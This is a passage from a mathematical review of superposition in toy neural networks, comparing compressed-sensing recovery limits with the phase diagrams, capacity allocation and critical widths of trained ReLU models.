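The second pass reduces the required width far more than any later pass. These figures assume that the interference stays Gaussian even for the most extreme of 10,000 readings, which goes beyond what Bayati and Montanari proved, so simulations might give somewhat larger widths. With any fixed number of passes, some error remains in the values, and it shrinks smoothly as the width grows. Each additional pass makes the error fall more steeply with width, and the boundary becomes sharp only in the limit of many passes.

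A network with ReLU layers and skip connections could carry out these passes. It could store the correction term's coefficient as a fixed weight, because the coefficient is nearly the same for every input (about 0.74 after the first pass at a width of 400). The main limitation is that each pass needs one unit per feature, which is 10,000 units here. A network with much narrower layers could not write out the full estimate between passes.

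Cowsik and colleagues suggest that real networks might cope with this by using several layers to separate the features they need, computing on features while they are still superposed, correcting errors as they go, or restricting themselves to simple computations in which errors have little chance to build up. Only the first resembles message passing, so a network with more layers does not necessarily recover features as well as ℓ1 minimisation would. Training a deeper decoder together with the embedding could also change how the features share dimensions. The artificial-data experiments by O'Neill and colleagues do not test this, because they fix the embedding in advance.

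## Recovery that tolerates error

A network may be able to work with approximate values or an occasional wrong feature, so exact recovery can be too strict a standard. This tolerance can reduce the width needed, by an amount that depends on the decoder and the sizes of the active values. The ℓ1 boundary does not depend on those sizes.

### Just below the ℓ1 boundary

In the common example, ℓ1 minimisation with a random matrix starts returning wrong vectors when the width falls below 307. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013), this is a second-order transition, which means that the typical error rises continuously from zero instead of jumping. *Critical Behavior and Universality Classes for an Algorithmic Phase Transition* (2015) derives how fast it rises. If the density of active values near zero behaves like $x^\gamma$, then just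 below the boundary $m^*$

$$\text{mean squared error} \;\propto\; (m^* - m)^{2/(\gamma+1)}.$$

For values spread evenly from zero upwards, $\gamma = 0$ and the error grows as the square of the missing width. If all active values exceed some positive minimum, the error instead grows as $1/\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the missing width as a fraction of $n$. This growth is continuous, but so steep that it looks like a jump in practice.

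State evolution, the recursion for message passing, explains the difference. Just below the boundary, small interference grows slightly on each pass until it is comparable in size to some of the active values. If those values range down to zero, a few are comparable to even very weak interference, so the growth can stop early. If they all equal 1, the interference grows until its standard deviation is about a quarter.

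The recursion needs the right threshold to give the errors for ℓ1 minimisation. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) provides a conversion between message passing and ℓ1 methods. Below the boundary, this conversion selects the fixed point at which the estimate has exactly $m$ positive coordinates. Solving for that point gives the following errors, as a share of the input's squared length.

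| Width | All active values equal to 1 | Active values uniform between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44% | 0.4% |
| 280 | 62% | 6% |
| 250 | 77% | 22% |

These predictions are for the large-system limit. With 10,000 features, the change from success to failure spans a few tens of dimensions, so measured averages would vary more smoothly near 307 dimensions than predicted.

With uniform values, accepting a 1% error lowers the required width from 307 to about 296, and accepting 10% lowers it to about 271. With values of 1, accepting a 10% error lowers the required width by far less than one dimension.

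### Noise in the measurements

If each coordinate of $h$ carries independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, exact recovery is impossible at any width. Donoho and colleagues studied how much the lasso amplifies this noise, using the ratio of squared error to noise variance for the worst distribution of active values, with the best penalty for that distribution.

The answer follows from state evolution in two steps. The total disturbance on a reading has variance $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 + E/m$, where $E$ is the total squared error of the estimate. In the worst case, when the active values are large compared with the disturbance, $E = m^*\tau^2$. Solving the two equations gives

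$$\tau^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - m^*/m}, \qquad E = \frac{m^*\sigma^2}{1 - m^*/m}.$$

In the common example, $\tau^2$ is $1.4\sigma^2$ at a width of 1,000, $4.3\sigma^2$ at 400 and $24\sigma^2$ at 320. The worst-case amplification becomes infinite at 307, which is also the Donoho–Tanner boundary. Earlier guarantees based on the restricted isometry property had established stability over a much smaller region. Donoho and colleagues described their method as a formalism rather than a proof and checked its predictions by simulation, though Bayati and Montanari's theorem covers the state evolution it relies on.

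The error can stay finite even when the ratio is infinite. With 50 active values of 1 and a width of 250, the total squared error of ℓ1 minimisation is about 38 even without noise. As $\sigma^2$ shrinks, the ratio grows without limit but the error stays near 38. Reducing the noise therefore removes the error at widths above the boundary, but some error always remains at widths below it.

The one-step readout has no such boundary, because its own interference remains however weak the outside noise is.

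### Allowing a fraction of mistakes

A natural way to relax support recovery is to allow a few wrong features. In *The Sampling Rate-Distortion Tradeoff for Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Compressed Sensing*, Reeves and Gastpar (2010) consider decoders that output exactly $k$ features, where $k$ is the number of active features, and let $D$ be the fraction of the output features that are wrong. $D$ is then also the fraction of active features that the decoder misses.

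When $n$ grows while $k/n$, $m/n$ and the noise level stay fixed, perfect support recovery is impossible, because with noise it needs a width of order $k\ln n$, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $k$. But a width proportional to $k$ is enough for any fixed error tolerance $D > 0$, however small.

One of their decoders, the matched filter, is the correlation decoder that Fletcher and colleagues studied. For non-negative values, it amounts to the one-step readout with a well-chosen common bias. Without noise, and with all active values equal to 1, it needs a width of

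$$m = \frac{k}{\sigma_D^2},$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the largest standard deviation of Gaussian interference at which the best threshold still keeps the fraction of mistakes down to $D$. In the common example, where a one-sided threshold suffices, this gives a width of about 390 for 50% mistakes, 1,040 for 10% and 1,930 for 1%. Recovering the whole support on 99% of inputs took 3,700, so allowing five wrong features out of 50 reduces the width by a factor of about 3.5. The best linear decoder, which also corrects for the average overlap between feature vectors, needs about 950 for 10% mistakes.

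Stronger decoders gain much less from the same tolerance. By the same calculation, message passing with a ReLU needs about 306 dimensions when 10% mistakes are allowed and 307 when none are. Maximum likelihood, an exhaustive search over sets of $k$ features, can hardly improve, because it already succeeds with $k+1$ dimensions when there is no noise.

Reeves and Gastpar define a decoder's stability threshold as the width above which reducing the noise can make $D$ as small as desired. This threshold is $k$ for maximum likelihood, the Donoho–Tanner boundary for message passing with the best soft threshold, $n$ for the best linear decoder, and infinite for the matched filter.

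This result is consistent with the one-step readout's finite boundary of about 2,500 in the common example because the two results use different limits. When $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, that boundary grows as $n\ln n$ and eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $n$. With 10,000 features, the logarithms are small enough that the boundary is still well below $n$.

How fast the mistakes disappear depends on the smallest active values. Reeves and Gastpar prove that $D$ falls at least exponentially with width when the active values are bounded away from zero. When the density of active values is positive at zero, as it is for uniform values, $D$ falls only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With values between 0 and 2, the one-step readout has an error rate of about 37% at a width of 1,000, 23% at 3,000 and 13% at 10,000. It finds most of the active features at all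 three widths, even though it has no boundary for recovering the full support at any of them.

### False alarms and misses in the common example

A one-step readout has a fixed bias, so it need not report exactly 50 features. With active values of 1, the readings cluster around 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50/m}$, as before. For a threshold $\theta$, the expected numbers of false alarms (inactive features marked active) and misses (active features marked inactive) are

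$$9{,}950\,\Phi\!\left(-\theta\sqrt{m/50}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 50\,\Phi\!\left(-(1-\theta)\sqrt{m/50}\right).$$

The sum is smallest at $\theta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{50}{m}\ln 199$, where 199 is the ratio of inactive to active features.

| Width | False alarms, threshold one half | Misses, threshold one half | False alarms, best threshold | Misses, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,100 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 41 |
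| 500 | 570 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

At a width of 300, the best threshold is 1.38, higher than the average reading of an active feature. The readout then marks only about 12 features as active, about 9 of them correctly. As the width grows, the best threshold falls towards one half and the number of mistakes falls from 45 to 10 to 0.06 at the three main widths, with no distinctive change at a width of 307.

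The boundary for recovering the full support comes from the same smooth curve. Mistakes here are rare and nearly independent, so the chance of making none is about $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the expected number of mistakes. Success on half of inputs requires $M \approx 0.7$, which the best threshold reaches at a width of about 2,100. Because success requires a perfect answer, a gradual decline in $M$ produces a comparatively narrow transition from failure to success. If five or ten mistakes are acceptable, the required width is much smaller.

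### Does compressed sensing cap superposition?

The upper bound that Elhage and colleagues put on superposition starts from a simple step: if no decoder can perform some task below a certain width, neither can the toy model. They took a known lower bound of order $k\log(n/k)$ and replaced $k$ with the expected number of active features. With $S$ for the probability that a feature is zero, this gives

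$$m = \Omega\big(-n(1-S)\log(1-S)\big),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". For fixed $k$, the original bound would allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width. At a fixed $S$, though, $k$ grows with $n$, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to $m$. In the common example, $1-S = 0.005$ and the expression in brackets is 265, the same as $k\ln(n/k)$.

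The first step of the argument is sound. The difficulty lies in the task to which the lower bound applies. It comes from Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, and concerns a fixed matrix and a decoder that satisfy

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_1 \;\le\; C \min_{x'\ k\text{-sparse}} \|x - x'\|_1$$

for every vector $x$, sparse or not. Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and a $k$-sparse vector has at most $k$ non-zero entries. If $x$ itself is $k$-sparse, the right side is zero and the decoder must return $x$ exactly. If $x$ also has many small non-zero entries, the error may be at most $C$ times their total.

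The proof depends on these small entries. It starts with a large collection of vectors that each have $k$ ones and differ from one another in at least $k$ places. It then adds to each vector every perturbation with ℓ1 norm at most $k/(3+2C)$. If two perturbed vectors from different starting points gave the same $h$, the decoder's single answer would have to be close to both starting points, which are too far apart. The perturbed sets therefore stay disjoint after compression, and comparing volumes shows that at most $(4+2C)^m$ of them fit in $m$ dimensions.

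The perturbations can spread over all $n$ coordinates, and some are chosen to make recovery hard for the particular matrix. If the perturbation is random instead, Do Ba and colleagues show that a width of order $k$ is enough to recover the original vector. But their lower bound of order $k\log(n/k)$ still holds if the matrix is random and the decoder has to succeed only with probability 3/4 on each fixed $x$.

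Their theorem for fixed matrices has a small explicit constant. With $n = 10{,}000$, $k = 50$ and $C = 1$, it requires a width of only 55. With $C = 2$ it requires 48, which is less than the 50 dimensions needed to recover arbitrary values exactly. The figure of 265 is therefore a scale for the common example, not a proven minimum.

### What the toy model would have to satisfy

Elhage and colleagues build a proper compressed-sensing decoder from the toy model, rather than claiming that the toy model meets this guarantee directly. The decoder keeps the toy model's $k$ largest outputs and adjusts their values to match $h$. Their theorem assumes that the toy model reproduces every $x$ to within a small Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ and that its embedding has the restricted isometry property.

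Taken literally, the first assumption cannot hold for any model with $m < n$. Some pairs of distant non-negative vectors have the same $h$, so the model gives them the same output, which cannot be close to both. The assumption makes sense only for sparse vectors, but the lower bound relies on vectors that are not sparse. Even for sparse vectors, keeping the $k$ largest outputs finds the right features only if every active value is large compared with $\varepsilon$. The toy model's active values range down to zero, so no fixed $\varepsilon$ is small enough for all of them.

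The restricted isometry property fills the gap in the argument but makes the rest of it unnecessary. If the property holds with a small enough constant, ℓ1 minimisation with the same embedding meets the guarantee of Do Ba and colleagues. The bound on the width then holds whatever readout the toy model uses.

A trained embedding need not have this property, which requires $\|Wx\|$ to be close to $\|x\|$ for every sparse $x$. A single feature with a zero vector violates it, and so do two features with opposite vectors, which cancel when both are active. Both arrangements occur in trained toy models. A model can also fail the accuracy assumption and still be useful if some errors are acceptable. At a width of 1,000, the one-step readout in the table makes about 10 mistakes on a typical input, so it is far from reproducing $x$, but it identifies 43 of the 50 active features.

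### The strongest case for the bound

A bound of the same form does survive if $h$ contains noise, even when the decoder may make some mistakes. The set of active features in the common example carries about 315 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits). Specifying it with up to 10% mistakes still takes about 256 nats. A dimension with signal-to-noise ratio $s$ can carry at most $\tfrac12\ln(1+s)$ nats, so any decoder needs a width of at least

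$$m \ge \frac{2 \times 256}{\ln(1+s)}.$$

This is the simplest of the lower bounds for large systems that Reeves and Gastpar prove in *Approximate Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2010). It applies to any embedding chosen independently of the input, whatever the decoder's computing power. In the common example, the minimum width is about 740 when $s = 1$, 210 when $s = 10$ and 74 when $s = 1{,}000$. If the noise level and fraction of mistakes are fixed, the minimum width grows as $k\ln(n/k)$ when features are very sparse.

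The one-step readout has this scaling even without noise, because it cannot remove its own interference. With random unit vectors, active values of 1 and a fixed fraction of mistakes, the formula $m = k/\sigma_D^2$ gives $2k\ln(n/k)$ to leading order. So Elhage and colleagues had the right scaling for a toy model that must identify nearly all active features, although the theorem they used does not establish it.

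The bound can also apply when the model drops some features, if $n$ counts only the features it represents. At a width of 100 and the common example's sparsity, with the unknown constant set to 1 for illustration, the bound would allow about 3,800 represented features. It would not limit how many other features the input contains.

Both versions depend on a required level of accuracy. For the one-step readout, the width needed is 1,040 when the permitted fraction of mistakes is 10%, 390 at 50%, and about 90 at 90%. A narrower toy model has a higher loss, but it does not have to reach any set accuracy, so the bound cannot give the width at which the lowest-loss model stops representing every feature.

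## A small trained model with features of unequal importance

With two or three features, the losses of competing embeddings are simple enough to calculate by hand, and comparing them gives the superposition boundaries. These losses depend on feature importance, which does not appear in any of the recovery limits.

### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues began with two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10 along one axis of their diagram. The other axis is the probability $p$ that each feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The colour shows the length of the second feature's vector and how much it overlaps with the first feature's vector.

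A second version of the diagram involves no training. It compares the calculated losses of three fixed embeddings and colours each point by the best:

- $W = [1, 0]$ drops the extra feature.
- $W = [0, 1]$ drops the first feature and gives the dimension to the extra one.
- $W = [1, -1]$ stores both as an opposed pair.

The lowest loss is continuous across a border, but its slope changes abruptly because two loss curves cross there. Physicists call this a first-order transition. The best embedding jumps at the border, so the extra feature's vector can go from length 0 to length 1 there.

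For three features in two dimensions, the diagram compares four embeddings. The model can drop the extra feature, drop one of the other two, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth embedding, a triangle with 120° between the vectors. This omission makes no difference when the features are rare and equally important, because the triangle has a higher loss than one opposed pair plus one dedicated dimension. With unit vectors and no biases, the losses are about $3p^2/8$ for the triangle and $p^2/3$ for the pair plus dedicated dimension.

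The loss for a single active feature shows where importance comes in. When only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two parts. Summed over $i$, they are

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the error on the active feature, which is large if the model has dropped that feature. The second is the interference on the inactive features, weighted by those features' importance. An opposed pair of unit vectors without biases makes both sums zero, so its errors come only from inputs with two active features.

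### Two features in one dimension

Suppose active values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the second feature has importance $I \le 1$. A model that drops the second feature does best to output its mean, $p/2$, which leaves the variance as the error. The first feature comes back exactly, so the total loss is

$$L_{\text{drop}} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

The opposed pair without biases returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are right. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. Both errors always equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two independent uniform values has a mean square of $1/6$, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so

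$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}.$$

The pair has the lower loss when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

With equal importances, the border is at $p = 4/7$. As $p$ rises past it, the slope of the lowest loss falls from $8/21$ to $1/21$. With $I = 0.1$, the border is at $p = 0.16$, and for very small $I$ it is close to $2I$. A less important feature must be rarer before it is worth storing, because dropping it adds less to the loss, while the interference it causes on the first feature adds just as much as before.

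The same losses give the borders for three features in two dimensions. If the extra feature is less important than the other two, the border is again at $4I/(2+5I)$. If it is more important, it gets its own dimension, and the other two form a pair when $p$ is below $4/7$, however large $I$ is. In a single dimension, by contrast, an extra feature with importance 10 shares the dimension with the first feature only when $p$ is below 0.16. Above that, the model drops the first feature.

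### The same answers from ℓ1 minimisation

The toy model's readout is much weaker than ℓ1 minimisation in high dimensions, but in the two-feature example the two decoders agree on every input. The decoder therefore cannot explain why the superposition boundaries differ from the recovery thresholds in that example.

Non-negative ℓ1 minimisation on the opposed pair solves

$$\text{minimise } z_1 + z_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_1 - z_2 = h,\; z_1, z_2 \ge 0.$$

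If $h$ is positive, every candidate has the form $(h+t,\, t)$ with $t \ge 0$, and the sum is smallest at $t = 0$. If $h$ is negative, the candidates are $(t,\, t-h)$, and the sum is again smallest at $t = 0$. The solution is therefore $\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(h), \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)\big)$, which is also what the toy model returns. Putting different positive weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ would not change the solution.

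Both decoders recover the input exactly unless both features are active, so their success rate is $1 - p^2$. Changing the features' relative importance moves the superposition boundary but does not affect this rate.

| Importance of the second feature | Border ($p$) | Exact recovery by the pair at the border |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 99.96% |

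The border does not correspond to any particular success rate. Even the best possible decoder would not remove the dependence on $I$. Since $h$ fixes the difference between the two values, any estimate consistent with $h$ has the same error on both features, so the pair's loss has a factor of $1 + I$.

The difference comes from the objective. If training maximised the probability of exact recovery, the pair would be better than dropping a feature at every $p$ between 0 and 1. The pair succeeds with probability $1 - p^2$, whereas a model that always outputs 0 for the second feature succeeds with probability $1 - p$, so the border would disappear for every value of $I$.

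Exact recovery gives zero loss whatever the importance weights are, so the weights can affect the choice of embedding only when exact recovery is impossible. They then determine how much error on one feature is worth accepting to reduce the error on another.

Changing how the loss measures error moves the border too. Suppose the loss is the error raised to the power $q$, and the model outputs 0 for a dropped feature. The pair then has the lower loss when

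$$p < \frac{(q+2)\,I}{2(1+I)}.$$

With $I = 0.1$, this puts the border at 0.14 for absolute error, 0.18 for squared error and 0.27 for the fourth power. Higher powers favour the pair because they penalise one large error more than several small ones, and the pair's error, which is the smaller of the two active values, is usually small.

A larger network behaves similarly. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a network to output the ReLU of each of 100 features, each active with probability 0.02. The network handles half the features and ignores the rest when trained on squared error, but uses superposition when trained on the fourth power of the error. The task is computation rather than compression, but changing only the loss still changes which solution the network learns.

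The border also depends on the distribution of active values, unlike the Donoho–Tanner boundary. For equally important features, it is at $4/7$ here but was at $1/3$ in the earlier example, where every active value was 1.

### Letting the lengths and biases vary

The formula $4I/(2+5I)$ comes from comparing two particular embeddings. Training can also adjust the lengths of the opposed vectors and their biases, so the trained model's border lies elsewhere.

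In a comment printed with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, without biases. He treated the inactive case as a separate spike at zero and handled the ReLU by integrating only over the region where its input is positive. This gives the loss for every pair of weights, without assuming that the minima are among the three embeddings in the diagram.

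He found a further solution, $W \approx [1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2]$, where both vectors point the same way. This "confused feature" regime, as he called it, occurs when features are often active and both are important. With equal importances, each output is half the sum of the inputs, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$.

This is less than the $p/3$ that dropping a feature costs when there is no bias to supply its mean. An opposed pair with the best length costs

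$$\frac{p^2(32 - 25p)}{24(4 - 3p)},$$

which is lower than the cost of the aligned solution when $p$ is below about 0.58. At that point the two vectors switch from opposite directions to the same direction, so the embedding has to jump. McGrath likewise reports that this transition appears to be discontinuous.

He found that another transition is continuous. As the sparsity changes, the minimum moves smoothly through weight space between solutions that resemble the standard embeddings. He thinks this explains why the trained diagram is blurry around the point where its three regions meet. In the fixed-embedding calculation, that point is at $I = 1$ and $p = 4/7$, where the loss is the same whether the model drops the first feature, drops the second, or stores both.

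With equal importances, adding biases removes the border at $4/7$. Take $W = [1, -1]/\sqrt2$ and set both biases to $p/2$. Before the ReLU, the outputs are $(x_1 - x_2 + p)/2$ and $(x_2 - x_1 + p)/2$, and their total squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as for dropping a feature. The ReLU then replaces negative outputs with zero, which always reduces the error because the true values are never negative. Some outputs are negative whenever $p < 1$, so sharing is better than dropping at every $p$ below 1.

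The same argument rules out the aligned solution when the importances are equal. If only the total is known, half of it is, by symmetry, the best estimate of each feature, so adding a bias cannot improve it. At least in this case, the aligned solution therefore results from leaving out the biases.

Biases hardly matter when $I$ and $p$ are both small, but the length of the second vector does. For $W = [1, -r]$, the loss is approximately

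$$\frac{Ip}{3}(1 - r^2)^2 + p^2\left(\frac{r^2}{3} - \frac{r^3}{6}\right).$$

The first term is the error on the second feature when it is active alone, which arises because the model outputs only $r^2$ times the feature's value. The second term is the damage to the first feature when both are active. A shorter second vector reduces this damage but weakens the second feature's readout.

Minimising over $r$ gives a best length of zero while $p$ is above about $2.34I$. As $p$ falls past that point, the best length jumps to 0.59, then grows to 0.75 at $p = 2I$ and 0.92 at $p = I$, and approaches 1 for rarer features. With fixed embeddings the border is at $p = 2I$, so letting the length vary makes the feature worth storing at a slightly higher $p$.

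### Capacity as a limited resource

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the choice between dropping, sharing and dedicating dimensions as an allocation problem. The capacity of feature $i$ is the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A dropped feature has capacity 0, and a feature with a dimension to itself has capacity 1. Each of two features with equal and opposite vectors has capacity $1/2$, and each of five features arranged as a regular pentagon has $2/5$. The features' capacities add up to at most $m$.

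Giving a feature more capacity normally reduces the loss. In the lowest-loss allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity to a feature with a higher rate would lower the loss. A feature has capacity 0 if even its first small share would reduce the loss at a lower rate than this common one, and capacity 1 if its last share still reduces the loss at a higher rate.

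Whether features share a dimension depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gets more of it. Dividing a dimension between features makes sense when returns diminish, but when they increase, the best allocation gives whole dimensions to some features and nothing to the others.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a different toy model. Its target is a single number, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, and the network approximates it by squaring $m$ linear combinations of the features, adding the results and applying a bias. The coefficient $v_i$ acts as the feature's importance, although it belongs to the target and is not a weight on the loss. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss with the best bias is

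$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the mean fourth power of a feature's value. The first sum measures how well the network represents the individual features, and the second measures interference. High kurtosis makes the first sum count for more, so some interference becomes acceptable.

Above a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian variable, there are three ranges of importance:

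| Coefficient $v_i$ | Allocation |
|---|---|
| Below $2\lambda/(\kappa - 1)$ | Dropped |
| Between $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ and $\lambda$ | Shares dimensions |
| Above $\lambda$ | Own dimension |

The number $\lambda$ is set so that the capacities add up to $m$. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the middle range disappears, and the $m$ features with the largest coefficients use all the dimensions.

A feature that is active with probability $p$, with active values distributed uniformly over an interval centered at zero, has a kurtosis of $9/(5p)$, which rises as the feature becomes sparser. Features can share dimensions when $p$ is below 0.6, where the kurtosis exceeds 3. At $p = 0.05$ the kurtosis is 36, and the coefficients of features that share dimensions can differ by a factor of up to 17.5.

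In an example with six features and three dimensions, five of the features have a coefficient of 1. At a kurtosis of 36, the solution gives the sixth feature no capacity when its coefficient is below 0.09 and a whole dimension when it is above 2.3. Its capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 between these values. At a kurtosis of 3, both thresholds equal 1, so the feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 at that coefficient. The quadratic model's transitions are thus continuous for sparse features and abrupt for dense ones.

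The ReLU model follows the same broad pattern, but Scherlis and colleagues found a large region in which its features have a capacity close to $1/2$, which they attribute to opposed pairs. The two-feature calculation for small $I$ shows how this plateau can arise. For $W = [1, -r]$, the second feature's capacity is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, which jumps from 0 to about 0.26 at the border and then levels off at $1/2$ as the features become rarer.

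Competition for dimensions also affects how well importance keeps a feature out of superposition. With six features in three dimensions, the ReLU model can leave a feature in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions, or in the quadratic model.

As Shi and colleagues point out, capacity is a geometric property of the embedding and does not specify a decoder or a recovery accuracy. Two features in an opposed pair each have capacity $1/2$ whether they are active together on 1% of inputs or on half of them, although recovery is far less reliable in the second case.

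### Transitions during training

The phase diagrams show which solution is best as the data vary. A model can also change abruptly while it trains on fixed data, and these changes need not match the transitions in the diagrams. McGrath found that the loss has two minima for some combinations of sparsity and importance, and that training sometimes reaches the better one from a much smaller range of starting points than the other.

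*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) distinguishes jumps during gradient descent from jumps in the Bayesian posterior as the number of training examples grows. The posterior is a probability distribution over the model's weights. It gives more probability to simpler solutions when there are few examples, and shifts towards solutions with lower loss as the number increases.

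Chen and colleagues studied six features in two dimensions, with exactly one active at a time. A regular hexagon has a loss of 0.048, and a pentagon that ignores the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069. The posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, but they never saw gradient descent make that change. They conclude that transitions in the posterior and transitions during training can occur independently. They exclude transitions caused by changing the data, which are the kind shown in the phase diagrams.

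### Unequal activity and weighted ℓ1 minimisation

A feature can also matter less to the loss because it is rarely active. This is not equivalent to low importance. Suppose two equally important features are active with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $p_2$ the smaller. Dropping the second costs $p_2/3 - p_2^2/4$, and storing them as an opposed pair costs $p_1p_2/3$. The pair is better when

$$p_1 < 1 - \tfrac34\,p_2.$$

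Making the second feature rarer makes this condition easier to meet. It reduces the loss from dropping that feature, but it also reduces the interference, because the second feature disturbs the first only when the second is active. Making the second feature less important reduces only the loss from dropping it.

With more features, a model can still leave a rare one unrepresented. Elhage and colleagues trained a model on five equally important features in two dimensions. When each was active 5% of the time, the features formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was made more frequent, the others moved away from it. When it was made rarer, the others moved closer, and below a certain frequency the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs with the rare feature at zero. They confirmed that the loss curves of the two arrangements cross at that frequency. Representing a fifth feature forces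 the other four out of their opposed pairs, so they interfere with one another even when the rare feature is absent.

Unequal activity can move a recovery threshold too, if the decoder makes use of it. Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues (2009), in *Weighted $\ell_1$ Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Prior Information*, consider two groups of features with different probabilities of being active. Their decoder minimises

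$$\sum_i a_i |z_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad Wz = h,$$

with one weight $a_i$ for each group. The rarer group gets the larger weight, which makes the decoder more reluctant to use those features. In simulations with 200 features and 100 measurements, well-chosen weights allowed recovery with more active features than ordinary ℓ1 minimisation did, and the best weights depended on how active each group was.

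The longer version, *Analyzing Weighted $\ell_1$ Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Nonuniform Sparse Models* (Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues, 2010), derives the threshold for Gaussian matrices by extending Donoho and Tanner's face-counting method. The threshold depends on the sizes of the two groups, their activity rates and the ratio of the weights, but not on the magnitudes of the active values. For two groups of equal size with 30% and 5% of their features active, the best weight ratio in the paper's numerical results was about 2.5.

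In the formula for the required width, each weight multiplies the threshold $\tau$ for its own group, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a separate $\tau$ for each group. The required width is then the sum of the widths the two groups would need on their own. For groups with 30% and 5% activity, weighting reduces it from $0.47n$ to about $0.43n$. By this formula the best ratio of weights is closer to 2, but 2.5 needs hardly any more width. Khajehnejad and colleagues prove a result of the same form for the case where every feature in one group is known to be active.

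In the pattern considered earlier, 1,000 of the 10,000 features supply 45 of the 50 active ones. Giving these features and the other 9,000 separate dimensions reduced the required width from 307 to about 202. Weighted ℓ1 minimisation achieves the same width with a single Gaussian matrix, using a weight about 2.2 times larger for the 9,000 rarer features.

The decoder uses these weights to favor more plausible explanations of $h$, so the best choice depends on how often features are active, not on their importance. If all the features are equally active, the best weights are equal, however much the features differ in importance. With suitable weights, unequal activity can lower the width needed for ℓ1 recovery, but Guo and colleagues found that it raises the width needed for full representation in large trained models.

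## A large trained model with thousands of features

Comparing the losses of candidate embeddings by hand is practical only when there are few features. For the common example, Guo and colleagues instead train the toy model at many widths and develop an approximate theory of the results. All features have equal importance, so importance weighting does not affect the boundary they find.

### Measuring how many features a model represents

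Each training run takes 30,000 steps, with 10,000 new inputs per step. Active values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The loss levels off before step 20,000, and runs of 50,000 steps give the same results. Guo and colleagues repeated some settings with ten random seeds, and the differences between seeds were too small to see in their plots.

They count the represented features with

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \|w_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \|w_i\|^4}.$$

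If 4,000 vectors have the same length and the other 6,000 are zero, $r$ is 4,000. Very short vectors add almost nothing to $r$, so it needs no cut-off between represented and dropped features.

In narrow models, the biases split into the same two groups as the vector lengths. The critical width $m_c$ is the smallest width at which only one group is left. The ratio $r/n$ rises continuously to 1 as the width approaches $m_c$.

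Even the narrowest models are in superposition, with $r$ larger than $m$. A model with a single opposed pair of features has lower loss than one with no overlaps, and so does a model that spreads the interference evenly. If a model represents $m + \Delta r$ features, with $\Delta r$ much smaller than $m$, the extra features reduce the loss by order $p\,\Delta r$. They also create interference with a variance of order $p\,\Delta r/m$ on each of roughly $m$ readouts. With a suitable bias, only a fraction of order $p$ of that variance contributes to the loss. The interference therefore adds a total loss of order $p^2\Delta r$, which is much smaller than the reduction when features are rare.

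### Deriving the critical width

The theory compares the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from representing it. Let $\bar v$ and $\sigma_v^2$ be the mean and variance of the active values, and let $q = \bar v^2 + \sigma_v^2$ be their mean square. For values uniform between 0 and 2, $\bar v = 1$, $\sigma_v^2 = 1/3$ and $q = 4/3$.

If the model drops a feature and outputs its mean instead, the error is the feature's variance,

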